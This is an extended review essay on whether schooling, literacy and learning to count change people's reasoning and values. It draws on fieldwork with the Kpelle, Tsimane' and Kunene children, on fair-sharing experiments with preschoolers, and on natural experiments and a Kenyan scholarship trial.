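Scribner and Cole suggested that schools make a difference because pupils constantly practise treating each new problem as an example of a general type. Earlier research with the Kpelle, also in Liberia, fits this explanation. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes an experiment in which Kpelle children learned which cards in a set counted as "correct". A child who works out that the red cards are correct can use that idea on the next problem, but one who memorises four particular cards has to start again. Unschooled children learned more slowly than schoolchildren, and the younger ones may have been memorising cards.

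Kpelle adults who had never been to school were asked to sort cards that differed in colour, shape and number. All of them found one way to sort the cards, but 35% did not find a second and 84% did not find a third, although they had as much time and explanation as they wanted. In *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, Scribner (1974) asked groups of West Africans to sort items and later remember them. People with some experience of school or modern life preferred to sort the items by kind, as Luria's educated groups had done. But every group used its own way of sorting to organise what it remembered. The unschooled groups were therefore organising the material too, so it would be rash to conclude from the card task that the Kpelle adults could not think in categories.

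One story suggests that people may know the schooled way of sorting and look down on it. *How Would a Fool Do It?* (Shields, 2008) quotes it from a 2007 *New Yorker* article by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. In the story, some Kpelle men put a potato with a knife, because a knife cuts a potato, and said that a wise man would do it this way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the men sorted the objects into foods and tools. The story has been retold several times and is suspiciously neat, so it is weak evidence, but Luria also heard peasants call sorting by category stupid.

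*Difficulties in mathematics class*, a chapter by Gay and Cole (1967) on Kpelle classrooms, gives reason to doubt that Liberian schools taught logic. Children memorised multiplication tables before they understood the English words. One boy knew at once that two times six is twelve, but had to count to find out how many eggs fitted in a carton with two rows of six. Pupils shouted out answers before the teacher had finished the question, guessing from what he usually asked. Another child, whose teacher had said that insects have eight legs, was beaten for bringing one to school to show that it had six, and the lesson did not change.

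Gay and Cole also met a Kpelle college student who accepted that the Bible was literally true, that it contained errors, that living things had evolved over millions of years, and that a felled "spirit" tree had grown back in a day. He had learned each of these from an authority he felt he had to respect. Gay and Cole noted that a growing number of schools were better than this. The adults in the Vai study may not have gone to schools like it either. Still, the child with the insect had learned that it was unwise to check what one is told, and that lesson could help a pupil with the syllogism about white bears, which requires an answer based on the questioner's words, whether or not one has any reason to believe them.

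### Tests of mental control

Psychologists have recently taken up this old question using tests of *executive function*, the abilities that let people direct their own thinking, such as holding something in mind, suppressing a habitual response or switching to a new rule. Most researchers have assumed that these abilities develop in much the same way everywhere. Richland and Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the building blocks of everyday cognition*, argued that scores on the tests partly reflect experience of school, because the tests ask children to apply abstract rules that have no practical use.

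Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave such tests to four groups of children and teenagers. They tested 76 in Britain and 73 Tsimane' in Bolivia, who went to school but often shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups came from closely related peoples of the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. The 70 in one group attended good schools, and the 64 in the other had never been to school.

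In the card test, a child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then has to switch to another, such as shape. British children can usually do this by age five. Kroupin and colleagues first checked that the children in their study understood the game and could sort by the original rule. Among children over ten, none of the British group and one of 41 schooled Kunene children failed to switch, compared with six of 31 children in Bolivia and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children.

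The groups differed even more when asked to repeat a list of words backwards. All the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children managed at least two words, but most of the children without good schooling did not, even after several explanations with examples. On other tests, the wider setting seemed to matter more than school. British children could name far more animals or foods in two minutes than any other group, and the two Kunene groups differed little. About a third of the British children could repeat more than four words in the original order, compared with only seven of the 207 other children.

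Kroupin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that schooling caused these differences, because nobody assigned the children to schools at random, and poverty or poor nutrition could also affect the scores. But they point out that ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which would be odd if their self-control lagged behind that of a British five-year-old. They also imagine a psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, who regards herding as a basic mental ability and would find that children in Boston do very badly at it.

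Critics responded in April 2026. Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the same data, looking at differences within each group. Older children generally did better, even among those who had never been to school. Schoolchildren with higher scores tended to do better in reading and mathematics, and many of these links remained after Niebaum controlled for years of schooling. So the tests measure more than time spent in a classroom. Schooling could still have a large effect on group averages, and it remains unclear what the tests predict outside school, since the only outcomes available were school subjects.

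Mazzaferro and colleagues objected that tests from Western countries are not valid elsewhere, and that researchers should test children in situations that suit their own culture. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, answered that this could hide how children cope with the demands of school, which is useful to know because many children in Kunene will go to school in future. The reply also argues that a child's readiness to follow an arbitrary rule may be part of what a culture teaches, so researchers should not dismiss it as a nuisance that spoils the measurement.

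That readiness is closer to a value than a memory span is. A boy who cannot say five words backwards lacks a skill, but one who can switch from colour to shape and sees no point in doing so just because a stranger asks is judging what deserves effort. The comprehension checks show that the children understood the rules, but not whether they cared about them, so the card test results could reflect either ability or willingness.

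### Refusing a premise

Luria's villager may likewise have been able to draw the conclusion about the bears but thought it wrong to do so. His refusal was itself well reasoned, since he held that only someone who had seen the bears could say what colour they were, and he had not seen them. He was willing to take the word of someone who had been there, but the researcher from Moscow did not claim to have been. Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, argues more generally that apparent errors in such experiments often come from how people understand the task and its sentences. Two of the three obstacles that Luria himself listed concern whether people accepted the premises, not whether they could draw a conclusion from them.

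If this reading is right, people should reason well once they have no reason to object to the premises. *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms* (Hawkins, Pea and colleagues, 1984) tested this with 40 children aged four and five at private schools in Manhattan. Each child heard 24 short problems and had to explain every answer. Eight problems were about invented creatures. In one, children heard that merds laugh when they are happy and that animals that laugh don't like mushrooms, and had to say whether merds like mushrooms. Another eight had premises that agreed with what the children knew about the world. The last eight had premises that contradicted it. In one of these, children heard that everything that can fly has wheels, and had to say whether birds have wheels.

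The order made a large difference. Children who began with the invented creatures answered 7.5 of those eight problems correctly on average, and usually explained their answers by referring to the problem's premises. Groups that heard the problems in other orders averaged between 4.4 and 5.7, which is no better than guessing, and mostly gave reasons from everyday life. Across all the groups, 112 of the 115 answers based on the premises were correct. Answers based on everyday knowledge were correct only a little more than half the time.

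So children who are too young for formal schooling can draw such conclusions, and what they hear first affects whether they do. But when the premises contradicted what they knew, they got only about one problem in eight right, even if they had begun with the invented creatures. Only one child reasoned from the premises fairly consistently throughout. The children also came from a highly literate city and may have heard many stories about imaginary animals, and an experiment with them cannot show what an Uzbek farmer was thinking.

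Hawkins and colleagues report that Scribner and Cole saw a similar effect of order among Vai adults. People who heard the syllogisms at the end of the session, after defining words and judging grammar, based their answers on the premises more often than people who heard them early. The earlier tasks had presumably shown them that the session was about words.

The best evidence comes from *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005). The researchers gave problems with unfamiliar or plainly false premises to illiterate adults who had never been to school and to adults with a little schooling. With minimal instructions, both groups relied on experience, as Luria's peasants had. When told to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Harris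 and colleagues used make-believe in the same way with five-year-olds in England and Brazil, some of whom had never been to school.

A sentence about a planet can show adults that they don't have to vouch for the premises, but it can't teach them to reason, so the refusals are weak evidence about ability, at least for simple syllogisms. This does not explain everything Luria saw, since the people who garbled the statement about gold may have found the problem hard to remember. Nor does it apply to the Kunene children who could not repeat words backwards. Kroupin and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a change of framing can remove the difference in syllogisms, whereas repeated explanations did not remove the difference in backward recall.

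### A standard of good reasoning

People who have been to school may answer the question about the bears only because they have learned that when a certain kind of stranger asks such a question, he wants an answer drawn from his own words. This is useful knowledge about a social situation, like knowing not to take a riddle literally. Dias and colleagues came close to running the test for value change that nobody could run on the villager with the ledger. Unschooled adults in their study gave the schooled answer as soon as they knew what sort of question it was, so by this test most of the difference in answers does not reflect a change in values.

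But the 37-year-old villager answered with a rule of conduct: "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!" He did not say he was unsure what the researcher wanted. Witnesses in court are supposed to follow the same rule. People who hold it treat restraint about what they have not seen as part of honesty, and they think less of someone who speaks too freely. If someone came out of school regarding that restraint as mere ignorance and admiring people who can argue from any premise, they would have changed their mind about what deserves respect in a thinker. A standard of good reasoning that someone respects for its own sake is a kind of value, even if it does not concern fairness or kindness.

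The fieldwork makes such a change plausible but does not establish it. Schooled people reason from the premises without being told to, which could mean that they have adopted the standard as their own or that they do it out of habit. To tell the difference, researchers could have asked them what they thought of a neighbour who declined to answer, or watched whether they accepted unverified premises in a dispute over land, but these studies did neither.

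If the standard did change, the Vai results suggest that the change came from school rather than from the script. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, give a reason this could be true even if writing was essential in the distant past. A style of argument that arose in written texts can later pass from teacher to pupil in conversation, without the pupil writing anything. What the pupil learns then depends on the teacher. A good school may teach pupils to enjoy following an argument wherever it leads. The schools that Gay and Cole visited were more likely to teach that the right answer is the one the person in charge expects.

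Gay and Cole report that more Kpelle chiefs and elders probably opposed the schools than wanted them. Families complained that a child who went to school lost interest in tribal life, avoided early marriage and moved away, returning only now and then, with a gift. These are changes in how people want to live, as are changes in religious and political attitudes, and they matter more than how people answer a question about the colour of bears. But pupils who avoided early marriage because it would interrupt their studies did not necessarily value marriage any less. Many pupils were also at school against their families' wishes, supporting themselves with odd jobs, so they may have wanted a different life before they learned to read.

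## Counting and fair division: field tests and training experiments

Research on counting tests values more directly than research on reading does, because psychologists have asked children who can count and children who cannot to divide things fairly. Among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, children who can count are more likely than those who cannot to reward hard work instead of giving everyone the same. In the United States, by contrast, a few minutes of counting made preschoolers share more equally.

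### What number words add to a sense of quantity

Human infants and many animals can keep exact track of about three things. Beyond that, their sense of quantity is approximate, though they can tell a large group from a much larger one. Pirahã adults, who have no number words, showed the same pattern. When Frank and colleagues hid the spools that participants were matching with balloons, the typical error was about 15% of the set, so someone trying to match ten spools would often be off by one or two balloons.

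The Pirahã had trouble even with some sets they could see. When the line of spools pointed away from them instead of running alongside the balloons, they did no better than when the spools were hidden. They got 12 of 36 trials right when the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a cup, but 50 of 56 when the spools stayed alongside the balloons in uneven clumps, because they could still pair each balloon with a spool. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports that English speakers have similar trouble if something stops them from counting.

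The Tsimane' language has words for numbers well beyond forty, but not every speaker can count that far. Benjamin Pitt and colleagues compared adults who could count to about twenty with others who could reach forty or more. According to the review in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026), both groups did fairly well at simple matching. In harder tasks, people switched from exact answers to estimates at about the highest number they could count to. Pitt and colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, that a count list "not only facilitates large exact number representations but also enables them". Frank and colleagues give number words a smaller role, because the Pirahã seemed to understand that a match had to be exact.

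Even a short list of number words works well within its range. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language that has twenty of them. On tasks that went up to twenty and needed no spoken answer, they did about as well as twelve Portuguese speakers.

These findings suggest that counting should matter more for some ways of dividing things than for others. Someone who cannot count can share ten cookies equally by repeatedly giving one to each side. To give seven to one person and three to another, they would have to choose a number and keep track of it while moving the cookies; without counting, they could make one pile look bigger but could not say by how much.

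### Bananas and cookies

American children usually learn to count at three or four, so it is hard to separate the effects of counting from those of age. According to MIT News' *What counts as fair?*, Tsimane' children learn at any age from five to eight. Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues (2016) used this wider range in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks when they learn to count*, which tested 70 Tsimane' children aged three to twelve.

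To test counting, the researchers asked each child to move four chips from one sheet of paper to another, then asked for more or fewer depending on how the child did. Two researchers who did not know the children's ages, schooling or answers about fairness sorted them into *full counters*, who can produce any number of objects on request, and *pre-numerical* children, who cannot. Shyness could make a child who can count look pre-numerical, but Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) found in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* that shyness did not hold back most of the Tsimane' children they tested.

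Each child then heard a story about two children who went to pick bananas. One worked very hard and brought back 18, and the other did not work very hard and brought back four. An interpreter asked the child to point to the harder worker, then to divide paper cookies between the two as a reward. Half the children had four cookies to divide and half had ten. Both numbers are even, so every child could give the two the same amount (an *egalitarian* division) or give the harder worker more (a *merit-based* division).

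The researchers left out nine children who pointed to the wrong picker and five who gave the harder worker less. Of the remaining 56, these are the numbers who divided the cookies equally:

| | Four cookies | Ten cookies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-numerical children | 8 of 17 | 11 of 16 | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Full counters | 3 of 12 | 3 of 11 | 6 of 23 (26%) |

The text of the accepted manuscript gives 14 of 33 for the pre-numerical children, not 19. But the manuscript's table of individual answers and its counts for each number of cookies both give 19, so the text probably has the egalitarian and merit-based counts reversed. The table also fits the reported statistics better, because with groups of this size 58% (19 of 33) is significantly different from 26%, but 42% (14 of 33) would not be.

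The result is still imprecise. After adjustment for age and the number of cookies, the odds of a merit-based division were about 4.6 times as high for full counters, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 19. That analysis did not adjust for schooling. A separate analysis found no significant effect of years in school, but with 56 children it could easily have missed one. Every full counter had at least a year of schooling, and on average they had about twice as much as the pre-numerical children. *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians* (O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues, 2023) combined data on more than 800 Tsimane' children and found full counters only among those who had attended school. A teacher who taught counting and also praised hard work could therefore produce much the same result.

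The individual answers give some evidence against that explanation. Eight of the 56 children had never been to school. None of the eight could count, yet five gave more to the harder worker. Eight children are too few to settle the matter, but their answers show that some Tsimane' children reward merit without having gone to school or learned to count.

The full counters rewarded work with a bonus rather than dividing the cookies in proportion to the bananas. A proportional split of ten cookies would give the harder worker about eight. Of the eight full counters who favoured the harder worker when dividing ten cookies, two gave that worker six, five gave seven and one gave all ten. Their rule was looser than the one the villager with the grain ledger adopted.

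But a child hardly needs to count to give somebody a bonus. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge this, especially for four cookies, where three and one look obviously different. They suggest that children want an exact rule that they can justify, and that pre-numerical children fall back on equal shares because it is the only rule they can understand and apply reliably. Gibson told MIT News that young children "probably don't know how to do the distribution". The groups differed significantly with ten cookies but not with four, as one would expect if difficulty were the reason. However, the study was too small to show that the number of cookies made a difference.

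Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that a child who learns that every set has an exact size may start to think that almost anything has one, including merit. That could change the child's idea of fairness as well as the child's abilities. The counting test cannot show which of these changes happened. In *Mastery of the logic of natural numbers* (2017), Jara-Ettinger and other researchers found that some Tsimane' children could count without understanding exact equality, and some understood it without being able to count.

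### Five minutes of counting

The American research began with children who say sharing should be fair but do not share fairly. In *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap* (Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues, 2016), 73 preschoolers divided four or six toys between two puppets, and another 92 divided stickers between themselves and a sad puppet. Older children made equal splits more often, but age no longer predicted equal splits once the researchers controlled for whether a child could count.

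In the 81 trials where children divided the stickers unequally with the puppet, they gave the puppet more than half 42 times and kept more than half 39 times. Greed does not explain this pattern, because greedy children would not have given the puppet the larger share so often. The pattern does not prove that the children were trying to share equally, since children who did not care how the stickers were divided might produce it too. The better evidence that they were trying is that children of this age readily say people should share equally and get upset when somebody does not.

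In *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers*, Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2022) tested whether counting causes fairer sharing in 316 children aged two and a half to five and a half. Number knowledge predicted fair sharing even after adjustment for age, working memory and the ability to suppress a habitual response. Some children then did a five-minute counting exercise while others did a control activity, and the counting exercise made their sharing fairer. The control group matters because children who share very unevenly the first time tend to share more evenly the next time by chance alone (*regression to the mean*).

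UC Irvine's *UCI-led study shows sharing behavior among young children* (2022) describes two studies. In the first, some of the 97 children practised counting with animal cards. The exercise improved sharing among children who had not yet mastered counting, particularly the older ones, but the researchers warned that the sample was small and the analysis exploratory. For the second study, with 219 children, they made the counting exercise more like the sharing task and asked children to count the stickers during the final sharing test.

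Five minutes is too short to teach a child to count, so the exercise probably prompted children to use counting skills they already partly had. In the second study, the children were still being prompted while the researchers measured the result. The villager had a similar prompt in front of her when she split the grain by looking at her ledger. Chernyak told UC Irvine that counting is a "behavioral tool", and nothing in the experiment suggests that the children came to value equality more.

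### Carrying out a rule

The Bolivian and American results are consistent with each other if counting helps children carry out a rule they already accept. In the American tasks, neither recipient had earned more, so equal shares were the obvious choice, and counting helped children make the shares equal. In the banana story, one child had earned more, and counting may have helped children decide how much extra to give that child. It would be hard to explain both results if counting had simply made children value equality more, or merit more.

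With ten cookies, 11 of 16 pre-numerical Tsimane' children produced exactly equal shares, whereas American children who cannot count often fail with as few as four or six items. The Tsimane' children were older on average, and may have dealt the cookies out one to each side in turn. Of the children whom Jara-Ettinger and colleagues excluded, three were pre-numerical and gave the harder worker four of the ten cookies, possibly because they tried to split them equally and missed by one.

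*Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors* (Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak, 2021) tested 85 children aged three to five on two tasks, each with ten stickers. In one, they could share the stickers with a sad puppet. In the other, a puppet had knocked its stickers out of reach and needed five more to finish a puzzle. Children who counted better came closer to an equal split when sharing, but no closer to giving five when helping. This suggests that counting is not only an aid to precision, because greater precision should also have improved helping, which had nothing to do with fairness.

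Sohail and colleagues take this as evidence that counting has a special connection with fairness, perhaps because sharing makes children compare themselves with someone else. A simpler explanation is that precision did not matter much in the puzzle task. A puppet that needs five stickers is no worse off with seven, and the children gave 6.8 on average. In the sharing task, an extra sticker makes the shares unequal. On this view, children count when they already care about an exact result, and counting doesn't create that concern. The order of the tasks also had a strong, unexpected effect, so the difference between the tasks needs to be replicated.

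### Merit before counting

If counting helps children reward merit but doesn't make them care about it, they should care about merit before they can count. Kanngiesser and Warneken (2012), in *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others*, had 18 three-year-olds and 18 five-year-olds fish for coins alongside a puppet. In one round the child got four coins and the puppet two, and in another the reverse. After each round, the child divided six stickers between the two of them in private.

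Both age groups kept more stickers when they had done more of the work. In a second experiment, with new children, the child and puppet always got the same number of coins. The children kept about as many stickers when each had two coins as when each had four, so they were comparing their own work with the puppet's. But the children were also plainly self-interested. About half of those in the first experiment ignored merit, and only a third ever gave the puppet more than half the stickers when it had done more of the work.

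This task made it easy to reward merit because there were six coins and six stickers, and the coins stayed in view. A child could match one sticker to each coin, as the Pirahã matched balloons to spools. Kanngiesser and Warneken mention this strategy. They did not test whether the children were full counters, so some of the three-year-olds may have been.

Other experiments make equal shares impossible. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe one in which three-year-olds had to divide a big cookie and a small one, and gave more to whoever had contributed more. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* cites a similar preference in three-year-olds for a character who finished a task over one who lost interest. Similarly, 14 of the 33 pre-numerical Tsimane' children rewarded the harder worker, although they could easily have divided the cookies equally.

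Children can therefore value merit before they learn to count, but learning to count might still lead them to rank it higher. A three-year-old who gives the big cookie to the harder worker may think that effort matters, but that equality matters more whenever an equal split is possible. If she later gives seven cookies to the worker and three to the other child, she may have learned how to make a division she already thought fair, or she may now rank merit above equality. Schwartz thinks that all changes in values are changes of rank, so the second would be a change in her values. The experiments with three-year-olds do not rule out such a change.

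### Where merit counts for less

A comparison of three societies suggests that children learn from those around them how much merit should count in dividing rewards. Pacific Standard's *How Children From Different Societies Divvy Up Rewards* describes research with children aged four to eleven in Germany, among the ≠Akhoe Hai||om (egalitarian foragers in Namibia) and among the Samburu (herders in Kenya who give authority according to age). Pairs of children used magnetic rods to fish for metal cubes. In one condition, the researchers rigged the game so that one child caught three times as many as the other. The pair then exchanged their twelve cubes for twelve sweets and divided these as they liked.

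German children who had caught more cubes tended to end up with more sweets. The ≠Akhoe Hai||om children usually split the sweets evenly regardless of who had caught more, and the Samburu children ranged from sharing equally to not sharing at all. There was one sweet for each cube, so a child could reward merit by matching sweets to cubes, without arithmetic. This makes it unlikely that the ≠Akhoe Hai||om children shared equally because they could not work out a division by merit.

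The Tsimane' results count against Pacific Standard's suggestion that rewarding effort "may be a strictly Western notion", although the tasks differed. The Tsimane' children divided paper cookies between two characters in a story, while the other children divided real sweets with a partner in person. The results also don't show what Tsimane' adults consider fair. Counting may have helped the children follow a local rule if adults approve of giving the harder worker more. But if adults usually divide things equally, the full counters were departing from local custom, and school would be a more likely source of the change.

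### When counting changes a judgment

In all these experiments children divided things, but counting can also affect how they judge other people. In *Counting promotes proportional moral evaluation in preschool-aged children*, Chernyak, Turnbull and colleagues (2020) showed 130 preschoolers pairs of animals that gave them stickers. In one pair, an animal with two stickers gave one away, and an animal with eight gave two. The children said which was nicer, and whether it was a little or a lot nicer. Adults tend to admire the one that gave half of what it had, but young children usually prefer the one that gave more stickers.

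Children who counted both what each animal had and what it gave rated the poorer animal more favourably than children who did not count. Counting only what the animals had at the start made no difference. A fourth group did not count but saw the animals share pieces of playdough, which had much the same effect as counting both amounts. Counting therefore seems to have made a fact easier to notice, and the playdough did this about as well. The children may have judged this new information by their old standard.

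It is also doubtful that the children were judging by proportion. The effect of counting did not clearly differ between pairs of animals, and in one pair both animals gave away half of what they had. Proportion cannot explain a preference for the poorer animal in that pair, so counting may have made children notice how little it had. Whether or not they counted, most children preferred the animal that gave two stickers out of eight to the one that gave one out of two.

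A change in values might instead take the form of respect for exactness. In *Not just what you did, but how*, Jacobs, Flowers and colleagues (2022) tested 184 American children aged four to six in four experiments. The children watched two teachers divide ten cookies between a puppet that had worked hard and one that had not. Both teachers reached the same result, but in most of the experiments only one counted. The children judged the teacher who counted to be fairer, even when the other teacher had spent as much time and effort.

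When the result was unfair, the children reversed their judgment and thought worse of the teacher who had counted. They took counting as a sign that the teacher intended exactly that result, rather than admiring it for its own sake. This is a sensible inference about motives, and a person could make it without any change in values. It also matters much less than an institution coming to value whatever its published figures measure.

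The children may still have thought that a fair person ought to be exact. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that children may come to value exactness because they learn to count, or may already value it and see that counting achieves it. The study could not distinguish between these possibilities because American children of four to six have usually learned to count. A study of Tsimane' children could, because some of them are still pre-numerical at seven or eight.

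Jacobs and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the Tsimane' result than the cookie task supports. They write that counting affects which principles of fairness children endorse, but then suggest that pre-numerical children may avoid dividing by merit because they cannot work out a suitable division. A child who cannot carry out a rule may still endorse it, and dividing the cookies once does not show how the child would have preferred to divide them.

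### An experiment to tell ability from value

Researchers could find out by giving pre-numerical children a way to reward merit without counting. They could tell Tsimane' children the banana story, then ask them to choose between two plates of five cookies each and a ready-made split of seven on one plate and three on the other. Seven is more than twice three, a difference that even infants can detect. On another day, each child would also divide ten cookies by hand between two different characters, so that one answer did not suggest the other.

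If pre-numerical children usually made equal piles by hand but chose seven and three from ready-made plates as often as full counters did, that would mean they thought greater merit deserved a larger share but could not work out the amounts. If they chose five each in both tasks while full counters chose seven and three, the two groups would differ in what they thought was fair.

The researchers could test whether counting caused such a difference by running a trial like the one suggested for reading. One group would get several months of counting lessons, and the other would get equally long lessons in something else, such as drawing. The same teachers should teach both groups and avoid examples about pay or prizes. The children would do both cookie tasks and also make choices that involve no numbers, such as which of two children should get the only fishing hook.

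If the lessons changed only the piles children made by hand, counting would have given them an ability. A lasting change in which plates they chose and who got the hook would be evidence that counting had changed how they weighed merit against equality. The study would need about 40 children in each group to detect a difference as large as the one between the original groups, and about 150 in each to detect one half as large.

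The same lessons would be more revealing among the ≠Akhoe Hai||om, who share equally, provided that enough children there had not yet learned to count. If counting helps people follow whatever rule they already accept, the children who had lessons should become more exact about equal shares. If counting leads people to value merit more, those children should start giving extra to whoever worked harder.

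## Schooling reforms and scholarship trials: does education change values?

Economists have asked about values more directly than the researchers who scanned readers or gave children cookies to divide. They ask people how religious they are, whether a man may beat his wife, or what they think of democracy. They compare the answers of people who, for reasons outside their control, received different amounts of schooling or different lessons. Several of these studies find changes in attitudes years later. But pupils get opinions, classmates and better job prospects from school as well as skills, so it is hard to say which of these changed their attitudes.

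### An extra year of school by law

A simple comparison of people with more and less schooling can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. In American surveys, people who stayed at school longer attend religious services more often. Yet over the decades, Americans' schooling has risen while attendance has fallen. Hungerman (2014), in *The effect of education on religion*, used changes in Canadian law to estimate the effect of schooling itself.

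Such a law creates a *natural experiment*, a comparison in which a law, a date or an accident, rather than people's own choices, determines who is exposed to the thing being studied. In 1961, Quebec raised the age at which pupils could leave school from 14 to 15. Pupils who turned 14 that year had to stay until they were 15, while those who had turned 14 in 1960 could leave earlier. The two groups were born only a year apart and were otherwise much alike.

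Suppose that 80 of every 100 pupils would have stayed the extra year anyway, so the law keeps only the other 20 in school longer. Average schooling then rises by 0.2 years. Suppose also that one more person in every 100 reports having no religion as an adult. If the law made no difference to the 80, that person must be one of the 20, so the extra year raised the share with no religion among those 20 by one in 20, or five percentage points. Dividing 0.01 by 0.2 gives the same answer. Hungerman found roughly these changes in Quebec.

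His full analysis used the census answers of about 755,000 people and allowed each province to follow its own trend. He estimated that one more year of schooling raised the share without a religion by 4.4 or 5.7 percentage points, depending on how he represented the laws. For the lower figure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 points. Neither schooling nor the share without a religion was rising systematically in the years before a law changed, which makes it less likely that the laws merely coincided with an existing trend. The result is still somewhat fragile. Without Alberta the estimate falls to 2.5 points, and without Newfoundland it stays about the same but becomes much less precise. In both cases the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

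In a simple comparison of the same data, however, each additional year of schooling is associated with slightly *more* religious affiliation. Hungerman suggests that people who enjoy civic life or abstract thinking tend to seek out both education and religion, which hides the effect of schooling.

Between 1971 and 2001, Canadians' average schooling rose by about two years, and the share with no religion grew from 4% to 16%. If everyone responded as the pupils affected by the laws did, schooling would explain most of that growth. But those pupils were about to leave school, and an extra year at university might affect other people differently.

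Mocan and Pogorelova (2017), in *Compulsory schooling laws and formation of beliefs*, applied the same method to 14 European countries, which changed their laws mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. More schooling made people less religious, and they prayed and attended services less. It also made them less likely to believe in lucky charms or take horoscopes into account. The Economist (2014), reporting on an earlier version, put the fall in superstitious practices at 11 percentage points for each extra year of schooling. Such practices were common, with two-fifths of respondents consulting horoscopes.

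People can give up horoscopes without changing their values. A woman who learns that the planets don't influence her week still wants a good week, and has only dropped a useless means of getting one. If she stops praying because she no longer thinks anyone is listening, that may also be only a change of belief. Her values have changed if she used to respect a devout life for its own sake and no longer does. These cases look the same in a census, and some of the people who told Canadian census-takers that they had no religion may just have become more willing to say so.

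### A scholarship for Kenyan girls

A randomised trial in Busia, a poor rural district of western Kenya, measured attitudes closer to values. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) followed girls from 69 primary schools. A Dutch charity offered scholarships at 34 of them, chosen at random by computer, and the other 35 served as the comparison group. In 2001 and 2002, sixth-grade girls at the chosen schools competed for the scholarships in the government's end-of-year exam. The top 15% each won about 38 dollars over two years, in a country where the average yearly income was about 400 dollars.

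The researchers interviewed 1,387 of the girls four to five years later, when they were between 17 and 21. Girls from the scholarship schools scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests of language, arithmetic and reasoning. They were also more likely to have attended secondary school, by 8.7 percentage points over a rate of 30% in the comparison group. Their attitudes and marriages had changed in some respects and not in others:

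| | Comparison group | Change in scholarship schools |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that men may beat wives and children who misbehave (0 to 1) | 0.25 | down 0.068 |
| Prefers traditional roles for women to equal rights (0 to 1) | 0.17 | down 0.01, not significant |
| In a marriage that her parents helped to arrange | 4.2% | down 2.4 points, weakly significant |
| Does not call her ethnic group "very important" | 11% | down 3.3 points, not significant |

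Acceptance of beatings fell by about a quarter. Views on equal rights hardly changed, perhaps because most of the girls already favoured them. Girls from the scholarship schools also knew more about politics and accepted political authority less readily, but they were no more inclined to vote or join community groups. Some evidence suggested that they had become more willing to accept political violence. Friedman and colleagues therefore doubt that the girls had come to reject violence in principle. They think education gave the girls a stronger desire to run their own lives.

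Two other results make it less likely that the better-educated girls had only become better at guessing what an interviewer wanted to hear. Schooled adults had been able to tell what sort of answer Luria's questions called for, but a girl trying to please is unlikely to have expressed more tolerance of political violence, as these girls did. Among girls interviewed before the election year of 2007, those in the scholarship schools were also significantly more attached to their ethnic group, although the Kenyan curriculum promotes national unity and a girl trying to please would have been expected to follow it.

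The fall in arranged marriages is harder to interpret because it is a change in what happened to the girls and may not reflect a change in their values. Parents may have given more say to a daughter with some secondary education, who may always have wanted to choose her own husband. Similarly, the villager with the grain ledger began lending across the river because a new ability let her act on an old wish. The estimate also depends on few arranged marriages, since only about one girl in 24 in the comparison group had one.

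Winning the prize explains little of the change in attitudes. The main results held among girls whose earlier scores gave them only an 8% chance of winning. If only the winners had changed, their acceptance of beatings would have had to fall by about 0.85 to lower the average by 0.068, which is impossible because the average started at 0.25. Girls who did not win also gained, probably because the competition made teachers and classmates work harder.

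The official lessons do not explain it well either. Kenyan teachers commonly beat pupils, did not tolerate challenges to their authority and taught by rote. If girls learned at school that nobody has the right to hit anyone, they did not learn it from their teachers' example. They may have drawn on their better reading and reasoning, on what they read outside class, or on the experience of achieving something by their own efforts. Girls from the scholarship schools were more likely to read newspapers.

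The Kenyan results on religion conflict with those from Canada and Europe. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that religion had become less important to the girls. Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Human capital affects religious identity*, studied another Kenyan programme and found that it moved people, especially those who had gained most in education and income, into traditional Christian denominations. It did not make people less religious.

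A likely reason is that Kenyan schools teach religion and often sponsor religious youth groups. Schooling can also affect religion by provoking a reaction. In Indonesia in the 1970s, Islamic schools responded to the spread of secular mass education, and religiosity rose as a result. If the direction of the effect depends on who runs the schools and what they teach, more education alone doesn't determine it.

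### The same skills with different lessons

Reforms that change what schools teach, but not how long pupils attend, let researchers study the effect of content separately. West Germany's constitution made religious education a regular school subject, and pupils who finished the highest type of school had about 1,000 hours of it, more than four times their hours of physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states began letting families choose a non-religious course instead, usually called ethics.

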